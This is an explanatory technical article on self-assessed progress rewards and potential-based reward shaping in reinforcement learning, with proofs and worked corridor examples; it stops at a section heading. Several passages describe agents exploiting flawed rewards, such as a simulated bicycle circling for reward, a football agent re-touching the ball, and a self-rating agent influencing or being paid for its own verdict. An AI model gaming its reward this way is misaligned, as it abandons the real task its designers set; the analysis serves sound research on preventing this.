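# Self-assessed progress rewards in reinforcement learning and whether they preserve optimal behaviour

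## What a self-assessed progress reward is

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward is a number it receives after each action. With a self-assessed progress reward, the agent, or some part of it, scores how good the current situation is, and the reward is the change in that score since the previous step. The reward is negative when the score falls. The evaluator can be as simple as a distance formula, and in recent work it is sometimes a language model judging its own answers.

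Engineers use these rewards because many tasks give a learner no feedback until the end. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door may wander for a long time before it has any evidence that one direction is better than another. Rewarding it for getting closer would help, but it might then learn to collect that reward and neglect the door. Most of the theory concerns the conditions under which this cannot happen.

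### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a wall at the left end and the door in square 4. It can step left or right. Each square is a *state* and each step an *action*. A *policy* is a rule, such as "always step right", that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. The *task reward* defines success. Here it is 1 for entering square 4, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The states, actions and task reward, together with the probabilities that each action leads to each next state (on a slippery floor a step might fail), form a *Markov decision process*. In this standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

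The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The *return* from a given moment is the discounted sum of all rewards from then on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the size of the effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start of a 15-step route and 0.84 at the start of a 17-step route, so the agent has a slight incentive to take the shorter one. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so squares 1 and 2 appear worthless. With γ = 1, walking straight to the door gives the same return as wandering for a thousand steps first, so both are optimal.

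The *value function* V gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the policy "always step right" with γ = 0.9, square 3 has a value of 1, square 2 a value of 0.9 and square 1 a value of 0.81. Square 4 has a value of 0 because the episode ends there. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Suppose light leaks under the door, and the robot rates the squares 0, 1, 2 and 3 by their brightness. Such a rating is usually called a *potential*, written Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* illustrates two ways to turn a potential into reward. The direct form uses the current potential as the reward, while the potential-based form uses the improvement in potential.

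In the corridor, suppose the robot starts on square 2, γ is still 0.9, and the robot receives the rating of every square it enters, on top of the task reward. Walking to the door earns 2 on square 3 and then 3 + 1 at the door, discounted to 3.6, for a total of 5.6. Moving back and forth between squares 3 and 2 for ever earns 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, for a discounted total of about 15.3, so the robot's best plan is never to enter the doorway. If the added reward is instead the change in the rating, the robot gains 1 for a step right and loses 1 for a step left. Walking to the door then earns 2.8, including the task reward, and moving back and forth for ever earns about 0.5.

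Even 0.5 seems too high, since the shuttle makes no net progress. It arises because each gain comes one step before the loss that should cancel it, so the loss is discounted one more time than the gain. *Potential-based shaping*, the version with a proven guarantee, corrects for this by also discounting the next state's potential, so the reward is γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

### The bicycle that rode in circles

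An agent can exploit a progress reward that doesn't penalise lost progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

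Riding in circles was a good solution to the problem as posed, because it brought repeated rewards that reaching the goal would have ended. On any closed loop, the rider moves toward the goal for part of the way and away from it by the same distance over the rest. When the goal is distant, one lap of such a circle includes roughly 40 to 100 metres of approach, all of it rewarded, and an equal retreat that is not penalised.

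Toryn Klassen, in a presentation of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), used a small numerical example to show how progress rewards can trap an agent in a loop. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal that gives a reward of 100, and it loses 1 with every step. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. Without discounting, repeating this loop earns an unlimited total, which outweighs the single reward of 100 at the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the loop loses 2, as it did before any progress rewards were added.

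Murphy describes a football-playing agent with the same problem. It earns an artificial reward for touching the ball, so it might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win the match. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this type to extra rewards that are not differences of any potential function.

The bicycle's evaluator used a measure of approach that the designers had fixed and the agent could not tamper with. The failure came entirely from the rule that converted this measure into reward, so it can occur even when the evaluator is accurate. An agent that rates itself can fail in the same way, and in other ways too, since it may be able to influence the rating.

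### What policy invariance promises

A *shaping reward* is any extra reward that speeds up learning. Adding a shaping reward F to the task reward R creates a modified decision problem in which the agent earns R + F instead of R. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. *Policy invariance* holds when the original and modified problems have exactly the same optimal policies.

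The first half rules out the circling bicycle, a policy that is optimal only with the extra reward, and the second rules out a shaping reward that discards some good solutions while keeping others. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping with a fixed potential always satisfies both. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

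This guarantee covers which policies are optimal, but not how long a robot takes to learn them. Suppose the corridor robot's evaluator were exactly backwards and gave its highest rating at the wall. With potential-based shaping, the door would still be the best destination, because the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the potential. But a robot that had just started learning would lose reward on each step towards the door, and might spend far longer near the wall than a robot with no evaluator.

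Policy invariance also doesn't constrain what the agent does before it has finished learning. A corollary of the theorem shows that policies that are nearly optimal with the shaping reward are also nearly optimal without it. But an agent early in training is usually far from optimal, and one with a large neural network may never reach a true optimum. A proof about optimal policies therefore doesn't guarantee that the bicycle agent will have stopped circling if its training ends halfway.

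The definition also assumes that the agent still receives the task reward R. Some designs add a progress reward to R, but others replace R with a progress reward, often because no usable task reward exists. When R is replaced, nothing in the reward can keep the agent pursuing the task if the evaluator is wrong.

When the change in rating replaces the task reward, the evaluator defines the task. In the corridor, suppose sunlight through a window onto square 1 makes the brightness ratings 5, 1, 2 and 3. The robot starts on square 2 and has a fixed number of steps, and its only reward is the undiscounted change in rating. The intermediate changes cancel, so the total reward is the final rating minus the first. Ending at the door earns 2 and ending at the window earns 4, so the best policy is to end at the window. Replacing the reward may be acceptable if the evaluator is accurate, but whether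 the best policy achieves the original task then depends entirely on that accuracy. With an additive, potential-based reward, a bad evaluator slows learning but doesn't change the optimal policy.

### The resemblance to the temporal-difference error

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already compute something much like a progress reward. An agent rarely knows its value function and has to estimate it from experience. In *temporal-difference learning*, it compares its own estimates from before and after a step. The temporal-difference error is r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor, and V(next) and V(now) are the estimates for the new and old states. The agent then adds a fraction of this error to V(now).

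Suppose the corridor robot starts with an estimate of 0 for every square and corrects its estimates by half of each error. The first time it steps from square 3 through the door, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for square 3 rises to 0.5. On the next trip, the robot receives no reward for stepping from square 2 to square 3, but the error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate for square 2 rises to 0.225. With each trip, the positive estimates extend one square further back from the door.

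If Φ equals V, the task reward plus the potential-based progress reward is the same expression as the temporal-difference error, but the two are used differently. The algorithm uses the error to correct a value estimate and then discards it. The agent doesn't try to make the error large. It still ranks its policies by the task reward, and with accurate estimates the errors average zero. Some algorithms also use the error to decide which actions to make more likely, but only as evidence about future task reward.

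When the error is used as reward, it becomes part of the return, so the agent has an incentive to go where errors are large and positive, meaning places that turn out better than it had estimated. If V is frozen, the theorem for fixed potentials applies and optimal behaviour is preserved. If V keeps learning, the reward for a given step shrinks as the estimates improve, and if anything pushes an estimate back down, the agent is rewarded again for the same surprise. Its reward then depends on its past estimation errors as well as its position in the corridor.

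### Progress within an episode and progress over training

All the rewards so far compare the agent's situation at one step with its situation at the next. A second family with the same name measures whether the agent is improving over the course of its training, either at the task or at predicting what will happen. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such rewards for curious agents in the early 1990s, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later developed them for robots under the name *learning progress*.

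Self-assessed progress rewards are a type of *intrinsic reward*, meaning a reward that an agent generates for itself. Murphy notes that intrinsic rewards can drive exploration without any external reward, and can also help when external rewards are rare. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the most popular intrinsic rewards into rewards for reaching novel states and rewards for prediction error. A well-known weakness of prediction-error rewards is that an agent may keep watching a television showing static, because the static never becomes predictable and so keeps producing reward.

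Learning progress avoids this by rewarding the change in prediction error rather than its level, the same kind of fix that stopped the corridor robot from shuttling back and forth. If the robot's prediction error at some spot falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the robot receives a reward of 0.4, and once the error stops falling it receives nothing more there. It receives nothing for watching static, because its predictions don't improve. The drawback is that the reward stops once the agent has learned what it can.

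For the theory, the most important difference between these rewards is whether they depend on the agent's place in the environment or on what it has learned. A brightness rating depends only on the square, so any two visits to square 3 get the same rating. Learning progress depends on what the agent already knows, so the same step in the same corridor can receive 0.4 one day and nothing the next. Ng and colleagues define a shaping reward as a function of the present state, the action and the next state. A learning-progress reward doesn't fit that definition unless the state also includes what the agent knows, so a guarantee for one kind of reward does not automatically apply to the other.

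### Agents that learn their own shaping rewards

Researchers were rewarding visible progress before there were proofs about such rewards. In the 1990s, Maja Matarić used hand-made rewards, which she called progress indicators, in her work on robots that learned to forage. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) objected that designing such signals by hand takes considerable effort, makes the agent less autonomous and may alter the optimal solution. They proposed that an agent facing many tasks of the same type should learn the signal for itself.

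The test used a simulated workspace in which the agent slides and turns a rod past obstacles until its tip touches a target. Five beacons emit signals that weaken with distance. In one experiment, the first beacon was always at the target and the others were placed at random, but the agent had to discover this. It practised in small worlds of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 squares. After each one, it fitted a predictor to estimate the values it had learned there from the five signal strengths, and then it faced a new 40 by 40 world with the predictor frozen.

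After just one practice world, the agent found the target for the first time in fewer steps than an agent that started from uniform estimates, and the difference was statistically significant. A second arrangement, with three beacons in a triangle around the target, gave the same result. Over repeated attempts in the large world, the trained agents took slightly longer to settle on a final route than an agent whose estimates had started low everywhere. Konidaris and Barto suggest that the trained agents first had to unlearn some over-optimistic ratings. The gain was therefore in how quickly the agent first found the target, which policy invariance does not determine, and it came in a simple, deterministic world with informative beacons. Konidaris and Barto warn that an unlucky set of practice tasks could leave an agent worse off than one with no practice.

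They used the predictor to supply starting values for new states, and noted that giving the agent its predictions as a separate shaping reward would be equivalent. Murphy cites a 2003 proof that, for agents that store one number per state, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ. The agent learns the evaluator from its own experience, but the evaluator stays fixed while the agent works on a new task, as the classical proofs require.

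## Proofs for an evaluator that stays fixed

The simplest evaluator to analyse is one that never changes. It gives every state a number before learning begins, and a state keeps its number however often the agent returns to it. For this case, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a progress reward in the right form leaves optimal behaviour alone. Take any Markov decision process with task reward R, and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. If the agent also receives

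F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

on every step, then the policies that are optimal for R + F are exactly the policies that are optimal for R.

The theorem holds even if Φ is inaccurate or makes no sense. Its few conditions limit how large the ratings can grow and specify what happens when an episode ends.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first shaping reward is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). Its second is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but this one arrives a step later, so the return multiplies it by γ and it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The term γΦ(s₁) now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and disappears. The same thing happens to every later state except the last. After T steps, the discounted sum of all the shaping rewards is

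γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This cancelling is called telescoping. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the second condition explicit. A finite list of states always meets it. An endless corridor in which each square had twice the rating of the one before would not meet it, and with γ = 0.9 the first term would grow by a factor of 1.8 with each step forward. In a task that ends, the designer removes the first term by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent's actions cannot affect it.

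The corridor robot gives a numerical example of the cancellation. Suppose squares 1, 2 and 3 have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, the door has a potential of zero, and the robot starts on square 2 with γ = 0.9. If it walks to the door, its first step earns a progress reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and its second earns 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8, for a total of −1. If it moves back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever, it earns 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, −1.1 and so on, and the discounted total is also −1. Both totals equal −Φ(square 2), so the two behaviours differ only in their task reward, which has a discounted value of 0.9 for walking to the door and 0 for moving back and forth.

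The sum is the same on every possible path, so its average is also the same when a slippery floor makes the robot's steps unpredictable.

A second proof works through the value of single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, in which s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E is the average over possible next states:

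Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Ng and colleagues subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The identity holds for any policy, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum without shaping also falls exactly 0.05 short with it.

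The argument requires that the potential Φ(s) not depend on the action. If the agent instead rates the action it is about to take, the potential becomes Φ(s, a), and the guarantee no longer holds for an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.9, and the agent rates them 0.3 and 0. Their shaped values are then 0.7 and 0.9, so the worse action looks better. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes the remedy, which is to add Φ(s, a) back to the learned values whenever the agent chooses an action.

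Bahrpeyma points out that the common summary of the theorem, that going round in a loop earns nothing, is slightly too strong. If a state has a rating of −10 and γ is 0.9, leaving it and coming back two steps later earns 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. The loop still brings no advantage, because ending the task immediately from that state earns 10 in shaping reward, and looping once before ending earns the same amount, 1.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.

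### What happens to a wrong rating

The cancellation explains why a bad evaluator can't change which policy is best. In the sunlit corridor, light from a window gives square 1 a misleading rating of 5, while squares 2 and 3 keep their ratings of 1 and 2. If the robot starts on square 2, stepping to the window immediately earns 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. But if it then stays there, pressing against the wall, each further step earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The discounted sum of those losses over an endless run is −4.5, so the total is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, the same as for every other plan.

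If the evaluator overrates a state, the agent gains extra reward on entering it, loses (1 − γ)Φ for each step it stays, and loses the rest on leaving. Over the whole path, the discounted gains and losses sum to zero, however large the evaluator's error.

But a learner doesn't experience the whole path at first. It receives 3.5 for one step and may go to the window many times before its estimates account for what it loses by staying there.

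### A perfect rating

At the opposite extreme, the evaluator is exactly right, so Φ is V*, the value of each state under an optimal policy. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for squares 1 to 3, and 0 for the door. From square 2, a step right gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step left gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. From square 3, entering the door gives the task reward of 1 minus square 3's rating of 1, which is also 0, and stepping back gives −0.19.

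Under this potential, an optimal action earns zero on average, and any other action earns less. The robot can therefore act optimally without planning, by choosing the action with the highest average immediate reward, because the potential already accounts for future rewards. This is a reason to build evaluators that approximate V*, even though the guarantee holds for any Φ.

Ng and colleagues built such approximations by hand. In one test, an agent crossed a grid to the opposite corner and received a reward of −1 for every step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An attempted step towards the goal therefore advances the agent about 0.8 squares, so they estimated a state's value as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives a state 8 squares away a potential of −10. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered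 flags in order, and the potential combined the number of flags already collected with an estimate of the steps needed for the whole route. The state had to include a record of the collected flags, since otherwise the same square would have needed different potentials at different times.

A perfect evaluator doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent V* as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only its initial value estimates. When all the estimates started at 1, or all at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Starting them at zero worked much better, but the agent took a long time to become steady. Shifting the initial estimates by 0.01, so that they slightly underrated the optimal actions, fixed this delay.

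This happens because the agent judges a step by adding the reward to the discounted estimate for the next state and comparing the sum with its estimate for the step it took. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and every estimate starting at 1, a correct step gives 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. This is below the estimate of 1, so the agent goes on to try every alternative. If every estimate starts at −1, pushing against the wall on square 1 earns a reward of −0.081, and the sum is −0.081 − 0.9, or about −0.98. This is slightly above the estimate of −1, so the agent tends to repeat a useless action.

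### Shaping as a head start

This sensitivity to starting values follows from a result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003). The paper compares two agents that use *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q estimates, one for each state and action, and corrects one entry after each step. One agent starts with some table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same sequence of experiences, they make identical corrections throughout learning.

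In the corridor example, squares 2 and 3 have ratings of 1 and 2, and both agents correct their estimates by half of each error. The shaped agent starts with estimates of zero. When it steps from square 2 to square 3, its error is 0.8, all from the shaping reward, so its estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.4. The unshaped agent starts with estimates of 1 on square 2 and 2 on square 3. It receives no reward for the step, but its error is also 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its estimate rises from 1 to 1.4. The two agents' estimates still differ by exactly Φ. The general proof uses induction over steps. Because Φ(s′) is the same for every action in the next state, it can move outside the maximum in the update rule, where it has the same effect as the shaping reward.

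The agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so except for occasional random moves, and the Boltzmann rule, which turns differences between estimates into probabilities. Adding the same number to every action's estimate in a state does not change how these policies choose.

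A fixed potential is therefore an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. This is why wrong ratings are harmless in the long run but can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. If the starting estimates are too low, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas with optimistic estimates in a deterministic world it grows only polynomially. A potential that makes an agent pessimistic everywhere could therefore be much worse than none, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

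The equivalence covers Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, including versions with eligibility traces, which spread each correction over recently visited states. Wiewiora proved it only for learners that store their estimates in tables. He left continuous states as an open question and suggested that shaping might still help an agent whose state representation is too coarse to store the potential. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence can fail for policies that depend on the absolute level of the estimates, and warns against assuming it for neural networks.

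Most current agents use neural networks, whose initial value estimates are hard to set, so Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential instead. If the network's estimates all start near 1 and γ is 0.9, a step that doesn't end the episode raises the agent's estimate only if its reward exceeds 0.1. Subtracting 1 from the potential of every non-terminal state adds 0.1 to the reward for each of these steps, which lowers that threshold to zero. The final state's potential has to stay at zero, however, so any step that ends the episode gets an extra reward of 1, whether or not it reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko warn that such offsets can draw early exploration towards poor endings or, with the opposite sign, away from all endings.

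Potential-based rewards may also speed up learning less for larger agents than the small examples suggest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal improvements in convergence speed for a simulated humanoid robot, although the potential-based rewards were far more robust to changes in scale than ordinary shaping rewards. The theorem gives reason to expect some of this robustness, because multiplying a potential by a constant produces another potential.

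### How far the "only" extends

The second half of the theorem is that the potential-based form is necessary. In Ng and colleagues' wording, any other transformation, apart from rescaling every reward, may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. For any shaping reward of another form, there is a task in which it changes the best policy. This doesn't mean that the reward changes the best policy in the task at hand, as readers sometimes assume.

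Suppose the corridor robot receives 0.1 for every step right and loses nothing for a step left, on top of the usual reward of 1 at the door. This bonus isn't a difference of potentials, but with γ = 0.9 it leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged because the task reward is large enough. From square 3, entering the door earns 1.1, while stepping back and forth for ever earns about 0.47. If the task reward is only 0.2, entering earns 0.3, so the robot does best never to enter.

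Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the theorem a third way, which shows how the transition probabilities matter. He treats a policy as a flow, counting how often it uses each state-action pair, with later uses discounted. All flow out of a state must have either started there or arrived from another state, so every term containing Φ cancels except those for the starting states. This cancellation works for all transition probabilities because F has the form γΦ(next) − Φ(now). With another formula, the terms cancel only for particular probabilities.

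One such exception is a shaping reward with the same expected value for every state and action. For example, a robot in a task that never ends could earn a bonus whenever a randomly flickering lamp came on. The bonus would not change its optimal policy, because the robot could not affect the lamp. If the robot could reach the lamp's switch, its optimal policy would change to include turning the lamp on.

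*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* characterises the full set of safe rewards for a single known task, and the potential-based family is only part of that set. A designer who knows the task well can use the other rewards in that set. Designers can't rely on such knowledge when an agent is meant to work in places they haven't seen, so the potential-based form keeps most of its importance for self-assessed rewards.

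### Leaving out the discount

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) mention that engineers sometimes drop the γ from the formula γΦ(next) − Φ(now). This leaves Φ(next) − Φ(now), which is what most people would write down if asked for a reward for progress. With discounting, this reward can change the optimal policy even when it fully penalizes every decrease in Φ.

Suppose an agent starts in state A, which has a rating of 0. State B has a rating of 10, and the agent can stay in either state or move between them. From A it can also take an exit that gives a task reward of 4 and ends the episode. The exit has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9.

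With the plain difference, moving to B and staying there earns a total of 10, because staying adds nothing. Shuttling between A and B forever earns 10 − 9 + 8.1 − 7.29 + …, or about 5.26. Completing the task by taking the exit earns 4. The agent therefore does best by moving to B and staying there, and even shuttling earns more than completing the task.

With the discount restored, moving to B earns 9. Each step spent there loses 1, and those losses have a discounted total of 9, so going to B and staying earns 0 overall. Shuttling earns 9 on the way out and loses 10 on the way back, which discounting reduces to 9, so it also earns 0. The exit still earns 4, so it is again the best choice.

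A little algebra shows where the error comes from:

Φ(next) − Φ(now) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next).

The part in square brackets is the safe reward. The remaining term, (1 − γ)Φ(next), is a bonus that rewards the agent at every step for being in a highly rated state, whether or not it is making progress. In this example, the bonus is 1 for each step that ends in B. An agent that stays in B receives it every step, for a discounted total of 10, while an agent that shuttles receives it every other step, for a discounted total of 5.26. The plain difference therefore includes the direct form, in which the rating itself is the reward, scaled down by a factor of 1 − γ.

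Choosing a γ closer to 1 shrinks the bonus but doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.99 the agent receives only 0.1 per step in B, but it now gives weight to about a hundred future steps instead of ten, so staying is still worth 10. Exiting is better only if its reward is more than 10. When γ is exactly 1, the bonus vanishes and the plain difference is the correct formula, but whether it preserves optimal behaviour then depends on how the episode ends.

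When γ is below 1, the correct formula can penalise real progress, which may tempt people to change it. Müller and Kudenko show that, from a state with positive potential Φ, an improvement smaller than Φ(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.9 and a rating of 10, the rating has to rise by more than 1.11 before the agent earns a positive reward, and a rise from 10 to 11 earns −0.1. With negative potentials, the formula can reward a decline, so a fall from −10 to −10.5 earns 0.55. These rewards can mislead an agent early in its learning. Removing γ would give each of them the expected sign, but it would also bring back the incentive to stay in B.

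### The rating of the final state

In an episode that ends after N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where s_N is the final state. The agent can't influence the second term, but it can influence the first because its actions determine where the episode ends.

Suppose a building has two exits, each one step from the agent. The first has a task reward of 1, but the evaluator rates it only 0.2. The second has a task reward of 0.5 and a rating of 0.9. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out the starting term that both share, the first exit is worth 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 and the second is worth 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, so the evaluator's mistake has reversed their order. If both exits have a potential of zero, they are worth their task rewards, 1 and 0.5, and the order is correct.

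Grześ uses a more extreme case, with task rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10, where the agent prefers the worthless exit for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. In his earlier doctoral thesis he had suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but in the 2017 paper he shows that this doesn't work, because the problem moves back one step. Suppose each exit lies behind a lobby with the same misleading rating as the exit itself. An agent that receives no shaping reward for the final step still keeps the one it earned for entering the lobby, so the second exit comes out ahead, by 1.26 to 1.08. If the final *potential* is set to zero instead, the last step subtracts the lobby's rating, and the totals return to 0.45 for the second exit and 0.9 for the first.

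The last step to success can therefore bring a large negative shaping reward. The corridor robot, for example, loses 2 on entering the door, so the positive reward for success has to come from the task reward. Potentials that estimate remaining cost, like the negative distances in the grid, avoid this penalty because they reach zero at the goal anyway.

When γ is 1, the final potential can be any constant instead of zero, provided that it is the same for every possible ending. With discounting, even a shared constant can change which behaviour is optimal. A final potential of 10 with γ = 0.9 adds about 5.9 to an episode of five steps and 3.5 to one of ten, so the agent has a reason to take a quick, poor exit over a slower, better one. Adding a constant reward to every step doesn't affect optimal behaviour in a task that never ends, but it can in a task with an exit. If the exit gives a reward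 of 0.5 and γ is again 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 per step makes leaving immediately worth 0.6 and never leaving worth 1.

The condition also applies when a time limit ends the episode. Many training programs stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, and whatever state it is in then counts as the final one. Grześ requires that state's potential to be zero when the episode ends there, although the state can keep its normal potential when an episode passes through it. With this condition, the guarantee is exact for episodes of any length. An earlier analysis by Eck and colleagues had found that without it, the guarantee holds only in the limit as episode length approaches infinity.

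With several agents, a nonzero potential at a final state can change which combinations of strategies are stable, as well as how one agent's options rank. In a coordination game that Grześ analyses, two agents make two moves each and can finish in states with rewards of 10, 9 or −10. No pair of strategies that ends at −10 is stable, because the first agent can do better by changing its opening move. If that state is given a large enough potential, the agents can settle there because neither has a reason to change its strategy.

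The theorem allows self-assessment at every stage except the last, where the potential must be zero. This condition is especially easy to violate when an agent rates its own work, because it is natural to end a task by asking the agent how well it did and rewarding the answer. If the final potential isn't zero and γ is 1, the progress rewards add up to the final self-assessment minus the first, so the agent is effectively rewarded for its own verdict in addition to the task reward.

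*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes a potential that treats failure in this way. Kim and Yun train language models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. They interpret the potential of a partial proof as the probability that the model can still complete it. The model cannot recover from an error, so the state after one has a potential of zero. Their actual reward scheme gives fixed scores to steps. They present it as an approximation to the potential-based scheme, so the theorem supports its design but does not guarantee its results.

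### Paying for gains and never charging for losses

Rewarding every rise in the rating and ignoring every fall destroys the telescoping, because each intermediate rating must appear with both a plus and a minus sign to cancel. Telescoping therefore requires negative rewards for lost ground, even though these can seem harsh, particularly when an agent has to step back to go round an obstacle.

In the example with states A and B, an agent that shuttles now earns 10 on every other step and nothing in between. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is about 52.6, ten times what shuttling earned under the plain difference, so leaving is better only if the exit yields more than that. Keeping the discount inside the formula only lowers the total to about 47.4, because the agent still earns 9 on every other step. The simulated bicycle rode in circles under this kind of rule.

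The rule also gives the agent a reason to lose progress. An agent in B earns nothing by staying. If it goes back to A, it loses nothing and can earn another 10 by returning to B, so the best policy includes deliberate setbacks. Grześ notes that early experimenters with shaping saw the same pattern. When agents were not penalised for leaving a rewarding area, they gained by returning to it many times.

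An agent can even earn reward without moving. Suppose a flickering light makes its rating either 4 or 6 with equal probability on each step. The rating rises by 2 on a quarter of the steps, so the agent earns 0.5 per step on average. With γ = 0.9, waiting for ever is worth about 5, which is more than the exit's reward of 4. Under the potential-based rule, the flicker would not affect which policy is best.

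Rewarding the agent only when the rating exceeds its previous best in the episode would end loops, since the agent could be rewarded for each increase only once, but it would still not preserve the optimal policy. The agent in A would first visit B to collect 10, then return and take the exit, whose reward the delay reduces from 4 to 3.24. It would complete the task with a total of 13.24, but the task reward alone gives it no reason to visit B first.

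## Proofs for an evaluator that changes as the agent learns

An agent that rates its own situation usually revises its ratings as it learns. It may give a square 0.5 early in training and 0.9 later, but the theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes that Φ never changes. Researchers used changing potentials for years without a proof. Most made the potential converge before the agent did, on the intuition that an agent can't converge while its reward is still changing. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that changing ratings can leave optimal behaviour unchanged, provided each state keeps the same score from the agent's arrival to its departure.

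### Scoring each state once

Let Φ_t be the version of the evaluator in force at step t. Devlin and Kudenko's reward for moving from s_t to s_{t+1} is

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t).

The agent scores a state when it arrives and subtracts that same score when it leaves, even if an update has since changed the state's rating. The scores therefore cancel as with a fixed potential, leaving −Φ₀(s₀), under the same conditions on bounded ratings and the final state.

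Even erratic changes in the ratings leave the discounted total of the shaping rewards unchanged. Suppose the corridor robot starts on square 2 with a rating of 1, and γ is 0.9. It moves to square 3, which gets a rating of 5 on arrival, then back to square 2, which now gets −3, then to square 3 again, which now gets 0, and finally through the door. Its four shaping rewards are 3.5, −7.7, 3 and 0. After discounting, they come to 3.5 − 6.93 + 2.43 = −1, the same total the robot would have earned by walking straight to the door. Devlin and Kudenko's demonstrations used random potentials that never stabilised.

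At step t, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ_t(s), so the best action stays the best. The proof also covers several agents learning together, where shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

However, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values no longer holds when the ratings change during learning. Suppose the starting ratings for his two agents are 1 for square 2 and 2 for square 3, and each agent corrects its estimates by half of each error. Before the first step to the right, the rating of square 3 drops to −2. The shaped agent receives 0.9 × (−2) − 1 = −2.8, so its estimate for stepping right falls from 0 to −1.4, below its estimate of 0 for stepping left. The unshaped agent started from the old ratings, so its estimate for stepping right rises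 from 1 to 1.4, above its estimate of 1 for stepping left. The two agents therefore prefer opposite moves after identical experiences.

Devlin and Kudenko argue that this disagreement is temporary for an agent learning alone, because both agents converge to the optimal policy under the usual conditions. A changing potential can thus keep influencing exploration throughout training, which starting values cannot do. When several agents learn together, the effect may last, because exploration can determine which equilibrium they reach.

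### One version at both ends of a step

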